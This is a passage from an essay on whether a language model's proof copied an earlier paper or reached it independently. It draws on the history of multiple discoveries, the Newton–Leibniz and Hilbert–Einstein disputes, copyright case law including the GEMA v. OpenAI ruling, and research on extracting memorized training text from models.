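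The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter rule in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983), under which two authors made the same discovery only if it was the central message of both their works. A passing remark doesn't count, even if later readers can see the whole theory in it. Patinkin's main case was the theory of employment that John Maynard Keynes published in 1936. Other economists of the time had written similar things, but Patinkin argued that their central messages differed from Keynes's.

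This rule is sensible for deciding who deserves credit for a theory, but much less useful for tracing where an idea came from. If the remainder trick is a minor step in the 1987 paper and the main step in the model's proof, the two works have different central messages, but the model may have copied the trick.

In mathematics, Whitty also distinguishes between rediscovering a theorem and rediscovering its proof. Kazimierz Kuratowski reached his theorem about which networks can be drawn flat by way of the topology of curves, while Orrin Frink and Paul Smith presented theirs as a result about networks. The historical tallies would count this as one multiple, because they mostly measure how often two people choose the same problem and solve it. When a user gives a model a statement to prove, the problem has already been chosen, so the match between the theorems is no coincidence. The open question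 is how often two solvers take the same route, which no historical count measures.

### Counts from complete records

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to search whole populations of projects or papers for multiples. Clancy collects several of these attempts.

| Population | Sign of a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 academics, surveyed in 1966 | Somebody else published the result first | About 2.5% of projects |
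| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams worked on closely related proteins at once | 2.9% of proteins |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the term in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
| 29.3 million biomedical papers | Later papers repeatedly cite two papers side by side | One pair per 2,700 papers |
| 6.3 million US patents | The patent office ruled on who invented first | 0.02% of patents |

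In Warren Hagstrom's survey of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, 1.2% of respondents said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects and doubles the figure to about 2.5%. At that rate, a scientist with 40 projects would have about a 64% chance of being anticipated at least once, which fits Hagstrom's finding that 63% of respondents said this had happened to them.

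The protein figure is probably the best of the five. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures they work out. Deposits are typically confidential until publication, so the archive shows that a second team had finished its work before it could read the first team's paper. The archive also covers nearly the whole field, and a protein's name is usually enough to tell whether two teams did the same work.

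Hill and Stein mainly set out to measure how much losing a race harms a team. The team that came second received 21% fewer citations and was less likely to publish in a top journal. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2023) estimated that losing reduced the chance of publishing at all by only 2.6%. Scientists in a survey expected a larger loss of citations, guessing that a scooped project would lose 59% of them, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). The same article reports that teams working on the most competitive proteins deposited their results two months sooner and did lower-quality work.

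Teams that had already deposited a structure rarely failed to publish after losing the race, so at that stage a rival's publication produced few of what Merton called forestalled multiples. However, the 2.9% leaves out any team that gave up partway through on hearing of a rival's publication, because it would have deposited nothing.

Biomedical papers are harder to compare than proteins, so *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) relied on the judgment of other scientists. If later papers often cite the same two papers together in the same brackets, the scientists citing them presumably think the two make the same point. Bikard's program found 10,927 such pairs. The two papers in a pair are worded very similarly, appeared close together in time and often sit back to back in the same journal issue, which is one way editors acknowledge a shared discovery. But a pair can qualify only if each paper has at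 least five citations and at least three papers with available full text cite both. Most papers may never have had a chance to qualify, so the pairs are a good source of examples of multiples but a poor basis for estimating how often multiples occur.

The rate for technical terms is too high because it includes authors who used their own new word in two papers, and Clancy thinks the true figure is nearer 2–3%. The patent rate comes from 1,329 disputes decided between 1998 and 2014, when American law still gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. Clancy generously treats all of these disputes as independent inventions, but the rate is still an undercount because it leaves out anyone who searched the records, saw that an invention was taken and never applied.

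For an ordinary research project, about 2–3% is a reasonable starting point, and Clancy finds that the rate is higher for ideas whose importance people can recognize in advance. The chance model's 42% is far higher, but the two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the model's estimate came from lists of celebrated discoveries, which attract many researchers. Also, if those lists missed nine pairs out of ten, as in the calculation above, they would imply a rate close to the modern one.

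### Would somebody else have found it later?

These rates all concern work done at about the same time. The 1987 paper is about forty years older than the model's proof, so the mathematician also needs to know how often people rediscover ideas over longer periods. Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54–67%. Clancy notes that the yearly chance could rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers turn to other topics.

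Direct evidence of independent rediscovery is scarce because people who hear of a discovery stop looking for it. Wars have occasionally kept them from hearing. After 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. In a 2018 study described by Clancy, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that they grew less alike every year until the war ended. If discoveries were inevitable at a given time, the two camps should have kept making the same ones.

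The Cold War lasted longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help before he put it to a Soviet colleague in about 1990. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

Neither case is a clean test, because titles show only what people chose to study. Two groups' titles may diverge because their interests differ, even if each group could have solved the other's problems. Still, the evidence suggests that much of the agreement between scientists in normal times depends on their reading the same journals. This makes common sources a stronger alternative explanation to independent convergence than Merton's theory would suggest.

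### Many people asking one model

The chance model is more useful for AI than for history, because μ depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt to prove a conjecture with an AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If a thousand people try, μ is 1, and 42% of the conjectures proved this way will be proved by more than one person. If three thousand try, the share rises to 84%. As more people ask AI models the same famous questions, simultaneous results should become normal, even if nobody copies anybody.

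The true share is probably higher, because attempts with the same model are not independent. Suppose a hundred people each try the same ten conjectures, with an average success rate of 1%. If the rate is 1% for every conjecture, μ is 1 for each. But if the model succeeds 10% of the time on one conjecture and never on the other nine, the average is still 1%, and that one conjecture will have about ten solvers. When two groups obtain the same proof from one model, as happened in quantum cryptography, the model is the obvious common source, and neither group's result makes it more likely that the other's was copied.

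A person who attempts more problems will also have the same idea as someone else more often, and Merton noticed that great scientists take part in a large number of multiples. If an AI company published a thousand results and the human rate of 2–3% applied, twenty or thirty would match what somebody else was doing at the time. One should therefore expect a few complaints from researchers who had the same idea even without copying, although each complaint may still have good evidence of its own.

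For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on a topic. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 were left. That model is now old, and better prompting might produce more varied ideas, but the number of outputs can greatly overstate the number of separate ideas. Two researchers who ask the same model for a project in the same small field run a real risk of getting the same one.

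### Agreement between different models

Ideas often recur even when one switches to another company's model. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 real questions with no single right answer and compared different models' responses. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Across their tests, the average similarity in meaning between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%.

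Many people would also choose a river as a metaphor, so this kind of agreement does not prove that the models learned it from the same text. Shared wrong answers are more informative, as they are in exams. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

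Solvers can agree more often than random picking predicts without sharing anything. If one wrong option attracts three-quarters of those who err, two unrelated solvers who both err will agree nearly 60% of the time. Stronger evidence of shared causes is that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, had more strongly correlated errors. Kim and colleagues also found high correlations among the larger and more accurate models, even across developers. Those models may have learned from the same web pages, or from text that other models wrote, or they may all be good enough to fail only on questions with a particular trap. The 60% agreement rate is consistent with any of these explanations.

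Whatever the cause, such agreement is weak confirmation. Merton lists confirming a discovery among the uses of multiples, but concedes that people sometimes reach the same error independently. Suppose that a model asked to check proofs accepts 80% of correct ones and 20% of flawed ones. One acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 4, and two independent acceptances multiply them by 16. Now suppose that a second model, once the first has accepted a proof, accepts it 90% of the time if it is correct and 60% of the time if it is flawed. The second acceptance then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 instead of 4, so the two together multiply them by 6.

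The same difficulty affects attempts to measure how often a solver working alone would choose 731 in the invented proof. If the mathematician gave the problem to twenty other models and ten used 731, she might take half as the independent rate. The likelihood ratio for the constant would then drop from 95 to about 2, and she would conclude that the match was almost no evidence of copying. But all ten could have learned the number from the older proof, or from something that repeats it. To get a usable rate, she would need solvers who had never been exposed to the older proof or anything that repeats it.

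## Documents and access in priority disputes and courts

Historians and judges also seldom have fresh solvers to test. They usually have two works, some dated papers and conflicting stories about who saw what. From these they try to establish whether the later author could have seen the earlier work and, if so, how far the later work had progressed by then.

### Newton and Leibniz

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz disputed who had invented the calculus. Newton had the method first but kept it largely to himself, and Leibniz was the first to publish it. In between, Leibniz read one of Newton's manuscripts. The chronology in Hall's *Philosophers at War* gives most of the dates before 1684.

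| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1665–1666 | Newton works out his method of fluxions |
| 1669 | Newton's *De Analysi* reaches Isaac Barrow and John Collins in manuscript |
| January–March 1673 | Leibniz visits London for the first time |
| October–November 1675 | Leibniz, in Paris, works out his own calculus in private notes |
| June and October 1676 | Newton writes two letters for Leibniz about his methods |
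| October 1676 | Leibniz visits London again and reads *De Analysi* |
| 1684 | Leibniz publishes his calculus |
| 1704 | Newton publishes a treatise on fluxions |
| 1712 | A Royal Society committee finds for Newton |

Leibniz saw Newton's *De Analysi* in 1676, when Collins, who passed mathematical news between scholars, showed it to him without telling Newton. According to *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute*, Leibniz took thirteen pages of notes on infinite series and none on the calculus, possibly because he already had a calculus of his own.

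Leibniz could have copied a passage in *De Analysi* where Newton gives a rule for the area under a curve. Newton justifies the rule by letting a quantity grow by a tiny amount, *o*, comparing the areas before and after, and dropping the terms that still contain *o*. A reader without a calculus would have wanted this passage most, while a reader who already had one would have wanted the series, where Newton was well ahead. The absence of notes on the passage therefore favors Leibniz, but only modestly, since he could have understood it without writing it down. The notes he did take are stronger evidence for him. Carl Gerhardt, who found them among Leibniz's papers in the nineteenth century, saw that Leibniz had put some of Newton's results into his own notation, so Leibniz must already have had that notation when he took the notes.

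The strongest evidence is a series of manuscripts from the previous autumn. On 29 October 1675 Leibniz introduced ∫, a long *s* for "sum". On 11 November he asked whether *d*(*xy*) equals *dx* times *dy*, tried an example and saw that it does not. He found the correct rule, *d*(*xy*) = *x dy* + *y dx*, later. Somebody working from a finished account of the method would hardly have needed to test the wrong rule. Unlike a mistake that two works share, which suggests copying, a mistake that only one author made on the way to the answer suggests independent work.

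These papers belonged to an interested party, so they need to be read with some caution. Somebody, perhaps Leibniz, later changed the year on one of them from 1675 to 1673. But even the original date is before Leibniz read *De Analysi*, so that reading can't have caused the discovery.

Leibniz could also have heard something about Newton's work earlier, on his 1673 visit to London. Sonar, in *Der Prioritätsstreit zwischen Leibniz und Newton*, links that visit to an accusation of plagiarism. Leibniz had described a method for working with the differences between terms of a series, and the mathematician John Pell told him that it was already in print. Leibniz wrote a defense saying he had found it himself. Newton's side later used the episode against him, but it is equally good evidence that Leibniz often rediscovered things. He also knew little advanced mathematics at the time and began serious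 study with Christiaan Huygens only after returning to Paris.

The other possible route, through Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, is harder to rule out because of its timing. He had met Collins in London, and he arrived in Paris and began working with Leibniz only weeks before Leibniz wrote the crucial notes. The historian Joseph Hofmann, who studied Leibniz's Paris papers in detail, found no sign that Tschirnhaus had brought the method with him. Nobody can exclude a remark in conversation, but the notes show Leibniz building on several years of his own work with sums and differences.

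Newton tried to show that Leibniz had more access than this. In a draft transcribed by The Newton Project, an online edition of his manuscripts, he claims that Leibniz saw his long letter of 24 October 1676 in London before the end of that month. This is doubtful, because modern scholars usually date Leibniz's departure from London to 19 October on the English calendar (29 October on the continental one), five days before the date of the letter. Newton also writes of another item that "it doth not yet appear that he did not then see the Demonstration". This would require Leibniz to prove that he had not seen something, which is about as hard for a person as it now is for an AI developer.

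In another draft from The Newton Project, Newton argues that *De Analysi* already implied fluxions, because it gave exact areas whenever a finite equation could express them, and only fluxions made that possible. Newton may have had the method in 1669, but that doesn't mean a reader could have recovered all of it from the manuscript.

Different notation proves little by itself, since a copier can rename things. Newton thought of quantities flowing in time and called their rates of change fluxions, while Leibniz thought of differences between neighboring values and wrote them as *dx*. John Keill, a supporter of Newton, accused Leibniz in print of publishing Newton's method under a new name and notation. In a draft in The Newton Project's *Unarranged fragments, mostly relating to the dispute with Leibniz*, Newton wrote, "We do not dispute about the antiquity of the symbols", then claimed in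 the next sentence that one of his symbols was older. The difference in approach is better evidence of independence than the difference in symbols, because Leibniz's 1675 notes show that he arrived at *dx* from his earlier study of number sequences.

Leibniz complained about Keill to the Royal Society, of which Newton was president. The Society appointed a committee, which did not ask Leibniz for evidence. Newton drafted its report, which the Society printed with a collection of letters as the *Commercium Epistolicum*. He then reviewed the volume anonymously in the Society's journal. The committee was right that Newton had the method first, but it was careless as well as partisan in implying that Leibniz had learned it from him. It relied on a 1672 letter about tangents that Leibniz had supposedly received. Nineteenth-century scholars found that he had received only a shortened account, without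 Newton's worked example.

After reading both men's private papers, historians came to accept that Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus independently. Newton's early manuscripts established his priority without the committee's findings, and Leibniz's showed that he reached the result by a separate path. Both men had also read some of the same earlier mathematicians, which explains part of the resemblance. The case for Leibniz would be much weaker if he had kept only the polished paper of 1684, and a finished AI proof is similarly weak evidence of independent discovery without the work that led to it.

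### Hilbert and Einstein

Albert Einstein presented the final equations of general relativity in Berlin on 25 November 1915. David Hilbert had presented his version of the theory in Göttingen five days earlier, and his published paper, which contains the equations, is dated 20 November. The two men had written to each other throughout the month, so either could have learned from the other. Many people concluded that Hilbert had the equations first, and some wondered whether Einstein had taken the last step from him.

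In 1997 Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported in *Science* that they had found printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December 1915. The proofs lack the explicit equations and contain an extra restriction on the choice of coordinates that Hilbert later dropped. So Hilbert revised the paper substantially after Einstein's came out, though the date at the top stayed the same. The find made it much harder to argue that Einstein took the equations from Hilbert.

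But part of one sheet is missing, and Friedwardt Winterberg argued in 2004 that it could have contained the equations. Other scholars point out that the surviving text contains a principle from which the equations can be calculated, whether or not Hilbert had written them out. Corry and colleagues do not think this amounts to having the equations. This second disagreement is about what counts as the same discovery, so finding the missing piece might not settle it.

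### How American courts infer copying

People rarely admit to copying or do it in front of witnesses. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of copying his songs in several hits. Some of Arnstein's songs were unpublished, and he alleged that Porter's "stooges" had ransacked his room. The federal appeals court in New York found this allegation far-fetched but sent the case to a jury, which found for Porter. The court's explanation of how to prove copying is still influential.

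A copyright plaintiff must prove both that the defendant copied the work and that the defendant took enough protected material for the copying to be unlawful. To prove copying, the plaintiff usually shows that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Access alone is not enough. If there is no evidence of access, the similarity has to be "striking", meaning strong enough to exclude the possibility that both authors reached the same result independently.

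In Bayes' rule, access raises the prior odds of copying, and similarity determines the likelihood ratio. A civil plaintiff has to show that copying is more likely than not. If the prior odds are even, any ratio above 1 is enough, but if they are 1 to 99, the ratio has to exceed 99. Striking similarity corresponds to a ratio so large that it can overcome very low prior odds.

Independent creation is a complete defense to copyright infringement, however close the resemblance. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" anew without ever having known it would be an author and could copyright it, though others could still copy Keats's poem. Under patent law, however, a person who independently invents a patented device can still infringe the patent.

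Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. American copyright law expressly excludes procedures, methods and discoveries. The mathematician's model could have taken the remainder trick from the 1987 paper without infringement, provided it used different wording. In *Feist*, where the planted listings proved copying, the defendant won for a similar reason. A ruling of no infringement may therefore have no bearing on where an idea came from.

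### Songs with and without access

*Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976) concerned George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" and the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". Both songs repeat one short musical phrase four times, then move to a second. "He's So Fine" repeats the second phrase four times, while "My Sweet Lord" repeats it three times and replaces the fourth with a transitional passage. Both songs add the same grace note at the same point. Each phrase was common, but experts on both sides agreed that the whole pattern was highly unusual. Access was easy to show, because "He's So Fine" had been number one in the United States in 1963 and a hit in Britain too.

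Judge Richard Owen concluded that Harrison had subconsciously copied a combination he did not consciously remember, and held that this was still infringement. The appeals court upheld the ruling in 1983. Psychologists call this kind of unconscious copying cryptomnesia and have since produced it in experiments.

The ruling gives a plausible account of how people copy, but as a rule of evidence it leaves a defendant who has heard the earlier song with few ways to respond, since sincere testimony proves only that any copying was not conscious. Almost any songwriter has heard almost any hit, so the unusual pattern is important evidence.

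*Selle v. Gibb* (1984) had the opposite combination. Ronald Selle had played his song "Let It End" two or three times in the Chicago area and sent it to eleven music publishers. He then heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" and recognized his tune. His expert testified that 24 of the 34 notes in the first eight bars of Selle's melody matched the Bee Gees' in pitch and position, and that the two songs could not have been written independently. The jury found for Selle, but the judge overturned the verdict, and the appeals court agreed with the judge.

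The appeals court required at least some evidence that access was reasonably possible, and Selle had only speculation. Suppose that, before anyone compared the melodies, the chance that the Bee Gees had heard and used his song was one in 10,000, and that the similarity was a thousand times more likely if they had copied it than if they hadn't. The probability of copying would still be only about 9%.

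The court also examined the claim of striking similarity. Selle's expert hadn't compared the two songs with other popular music, or with the Bee Gees' earlier work, so he could not say how often such a melody turns up without copying. The Bee Gees had witnesses who saw them write the song at a French château, and a work tape from the sessions. The tape showed the melody taking shape, so it served much the same purpose as Leibniz's notes.

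Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, used to require less similarity when access was strong, under what they called the inverse ratio rule. The appeals court abandoned the rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a case about whether the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied an earlier instrumental by the band Spirit. A jury had found that Led Zeppelin had access to the earlier piece but that the two were not similar enough in their protected elements. Both use a descending line that had been common in music for centuries, so an older common source was an obvious explanation for the resemblance.

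The old rule is partly right, because similarities do not have to be as improbable to prove copying when the prior odds of copying are higher. But courts had also applied it to the second question in *Arnstein*, whether the defendant took too much protected material, and access is irrelevant to that question. The Ninth Circuit added that access means less and less when anyone can stream a work on demand, and that the rule unfairly favored the owners of popular works. If everyone can hear a song, the defendant's access to it hardly raises the odds of copying.

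### Clean rooms

Companies sometimes create evidence of independence before anyone accuses them of copying. The standard example is Phoenix Technologies' replacement, written in the 1980s, for the software that started IBM's first personal computers. IBM had printed its code in a technical manual, so a programmer who had read the manual could not credibly claim to have written similar code independently. Phoenix had one group study IBM's program and write a specification of what it did. Programmers who had never seen the code then wrote a new program from the specification, and the company kept records of what passed between the two groups.

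A clean room can also show how much similarity to expect without copying. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode (low-level instructions) in its processors. NEC had an engineer write microcode for the same hardware in a clean room. His version resembled Intel's in many of the same places as NEC's did, and the judge took this as strong evidence that the hardware had dictated those similarities. One engineer is a tiny sample, but his work provided an estimate of how a solver would proceed without having seen the source, which the mathematician lacks.

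A clean room can show independence only for what the specification leaves out. The second group at Phoenix knew what IBM's program did, because the first group had told them. The clean room was evidence that they wrote the code independently, which is all that copyright requires, but not that they came up with the ideas independently. For a proof, the solver should receive the statement and nothing about the method. A programmer who uses a language model inside a clean room may also copy the original indirectly, if the model was trained on it.

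### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely for GEMA in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data of the two models in the case, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so access was not at issue.

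GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions, such as what the text, chorus or first verse of a named song was. They used both ordinary GPT-4 chats and custom assistants built on GPT-4o. The chatbot did not search the web, so it could not have been reading the lyrics from a page it had just opened.

OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and only reflect patterns from the whole training set. It described their output as independent and original generation. It also objected that the lawyers had provoked the results by running the prompts repeatedly and telling the custom assistants that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. Most of the outputs contained invented lines, which OpenAI thought showed hallucination rather than reproduction.

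OpenAI gave a model a riddle with thirteen questions to illustrate how a user can provoke an output. The questions asked for things like another word for "without breath", the result of six times six and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper in the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed two lines from each of two of the disputed songs. The court accepted that users can provoke an output, but thought the example helped GEMA. In the riddle, the user supplied the lyrics piece by piece, as the adult does in Boden's *Macbeth* example, whereas GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title.

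The court (LG München I) concluded that the models must contain the lyrics, because the lyrics were in the training data, simple prompts produced recognizable parts of them, and they were too long and complex for this to be chance. The outputs were therefore not a "double creation", the German term for two people independently making the same work. The court added that when the training data is unknown, researchers can look instead at the probability a model assigns to each word, which is usually very high for text it has memorized.

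The court did not calculate any probabilities, but a rough calculation supports the argument. The shortest passage it examined in detail is four lines from "Männer", which contain 15 words, four of them the title word. Suppose a model without the lyrics began every line with that word and guessed each of the other eleven correctly one time in five, which is generous. It would produce the passage about once in 49 million attempts. A few lawyers could not prompt it often enough to make a chance match likely. The invented verses around the correct lines do not help OpenAI either, because errors in those verses do not explain how the model reproduced other lines exactly.

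This reasoning works well for lyrics but carries over poorly to ideas. Every correct copy of a lyric on the web goes back to the same original, so it hardly matters which page the model learned it from, and nobody needs those particular 15 words to write a song about men. A proof can have several real sources, and the theorem restricts how it can be proved, so two solvers may need the same lemma.

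The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and a case tracker's entry for *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich in September 2026. GEMA had asked the Munich judges to refer the European legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice, but they did not. JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has also called for clarification at the European level.

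### Other rulings on AI

In July 2026 the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. Munich Regional Court I (2026) records that Suno had trained on the six musical works in dispute. GEMA's side typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "70s, Disco", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. It then compared the resulting music with the originals.

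The number of attempts matters more here. GEMA's side entered 176 identical prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and Suno returns two recordings per prompt, for a total of 352. GEMA said that other recordings infringed too and that it had chosen the clearest ones. If an independent recording had a one-in-10,000 chance of matching the melody that closely, the chance of at least one such match among 352 would be about 3.5%. For "Mambo No. 5", with only four prompts and eight recordings, it would be less than 0.1%. Lyrics also restrict a tune's rhythm, so any composer given the same words is likely to write a somewhat similar tune.

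The court found that the model had memorized the music, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), and compared this with storing a picture as a JPEG or a song as an MP3, formats that also discard some of the original.

A week before the OpenAI ruling, a London court had gone the other way on a related issue in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It did not accept that an image generator's weights contained copies of its training pictures. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* describes storage as a major point of disagreement between the London and Munich courts, but argues that a model's ability to reproduce a work is what matters in the end. The legal status of the weights is also a side issue for tracing an output, because a model may have learned a passage from a source even if a court would not call its weights a copy.

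The most useful American ruling for distinguishing copying from a common source is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), although it concerns people's work rather than a model's output. Ross had trained a legal search tool on memos that contractors wrote with the help of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court opinions. A memo could resemble a headnote because both restated the same opinion, so Judge Stephanos Bibas looked for memo questions that closely followed the headnote but not the opinion. He found copying on this basis for 2,243 headnotes. The mathematician could similarly check whether the model's proof is closer to the 1987 paper than to the 1960s textbook that both might have used.

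In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also from 2025, the authors' expert could not get Meta's Llama models to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books. This did not decide the case, since nobody disputed that Meta had trained on the books. It is also weak evidence about whether the models had learned plots or ideas from them.

### When every model has access

Evidence of access is informative only if copiers are more likely than other people to have had access. Few songwriters had heard "Let It End", so proof that the Bee Gees had heard it would have changed the case. A model that copied the 1987 paper had access to it. If large models have trained on most public text, a model that worked out the argument itself probably did too, so the likelihood ratio of access is close to 1.

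In December 2025 members of the French Senate proposed a law under which courts would presume that an AI developer had used a protected work if there was a plausible sign of it. Such a presumption would help authors who cannot inspect the training data. But it could not show whether a model's output was copied from the work or the model had only been trained on it.

The argument for copying then has to rest on the similarities alone. The demanding approach of *Selle* is a better guide here than the inverse ratio rule, because the court asked both how alike the works were and whether a common source or the conventions of the genre would explain the likeness.

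Access can again help distinguish copying from convergence if training records show more than whether a text was present. LG München I cites research suggesting that models memorize a text mainly because it appears many times in the training data. A hit song's lyrics may appear on thousands of pages, while the 1987 paper may appear only once, in a bad scan. Records could also show that a source arrived after training ended or that the developer had removed it, which would be much stronger evidence against copying than the source's presence would be for it.

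Developers hold nearly all of these records. GEMA complained that OpenAI treated its training data as a trade secret, and the Munich court issued two secrecy orders during the case. Courts can force disclosure. In the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. Those conversations contain users' prompts and the models' outputs, but they don't show what the models had learned from. Outsiders also need to be able to check that training records date from the time of training, since even Leibniz's notes turned out to have an altered year.

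## Searching training text for a match

People who cannot see a developer's records can still test the model by giving it the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces a long, distinctive passage, a copy of that passage was almost certainly in the training data. A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can search all of it for the words of an output.

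### Extraction tests

Researchers call it extraction when a model reproduces training text in this way. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the best-known early studies between 2021 and 2023. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), such attacks used fairly small models and treated the public internet as a stand-in for the training data, which gave a loose lower bound on what a model had memorized. In the test that became standard, the researcher takes 100 tokens of real training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether its most probable continuation matches the other 50 exactly.

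A passage can fail this test and still come out often, because chatbots usually choose each token with some randomness instead of always taking the likeliest one. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed calculating how probable the exact passage is:

$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50}P(\text{token}_t\mid\text{prompt and earlier tokens})$$

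If the model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage about 60% of the time, since 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.6. At 0.9 per token, the probability falls to about 0.5%. At 0.5 per token, it is about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, even though the model is still predicting rather well. Similarly, a person who has never seen a particular page can guess many of its words, but not fifty in a row.

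If the weights are public, one run of the model over the text gives all fifty probabilities, so nobody has to wait for the model to generate the passage.

### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that a model would produce the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, equivalent to about 87% per token.

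The table gives the share of each of two books that lies in passages with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the suit against Meta.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
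| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A model's average memorization rate is a poor guide to whether it has memorized a particular document. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it has memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and a little help at the chapter breaks, it also regenerated a near-exact copy of the whole first *Harry Potter* book.

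Popularity probably explains part of the difference between books, since people quote and repost famous ones widely online. It can't explain why models differ on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size have memorized 4% and 6%. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues also extracted long, near-verbatim passages of some books from commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

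Prompt length also matters. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A model that fails to continue the 1987 paper when given one sentence might succeed when given a page.

They also ran the test on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could continue the text of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* in only four small areas, which contained famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had memorized those words, but anyone who knew them only from Coates's book would have named the wrong source. Extraction shows that a model has learned a string, but it doesn't identify the source, because the same string can appear in thousands of documents.

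### Text that a model can rebuild

A passage can also have a high probability because it is easy to predict. After "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", a model can continue the count without having memorized the document.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that the Pythia family of models could reproduce. Their models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and a passage qualified if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They divided these passages into three groups:

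- **Recitation** covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licenses and Bible verses.
- **Reconstruction** covers passages that repeat a short sequence or count upwards. A model can produce such a passage perfectly even if it never appeared in training.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, which means passages that are fairly rare and do not follow either pattern.

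Recitation was the largest group at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of reproduced passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. If the 1987 paper appeared once in the training data, a model that could reproduce it would be recollecting it. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollection was less likely when a rare passage contained rare tokens, so an obscure paper with odd notation is likely to be harder to extract.

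The recollection figures probably overstate how much models retain from rare documents. The rules for reconstruction catch only repetition and counting, but much of the "recollected" code follows other templates. The recollected prose is often legal or religious text that exists in many slightly different versions, so the model may have seen dozens of near copies of a passage whose exact wording is rare.

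Proofs contain a lot of text that a model can rebuild. Once an author has chosen the notation and stated a lemma, several lines of algebra may follow almost automatically.

### How high is high enough

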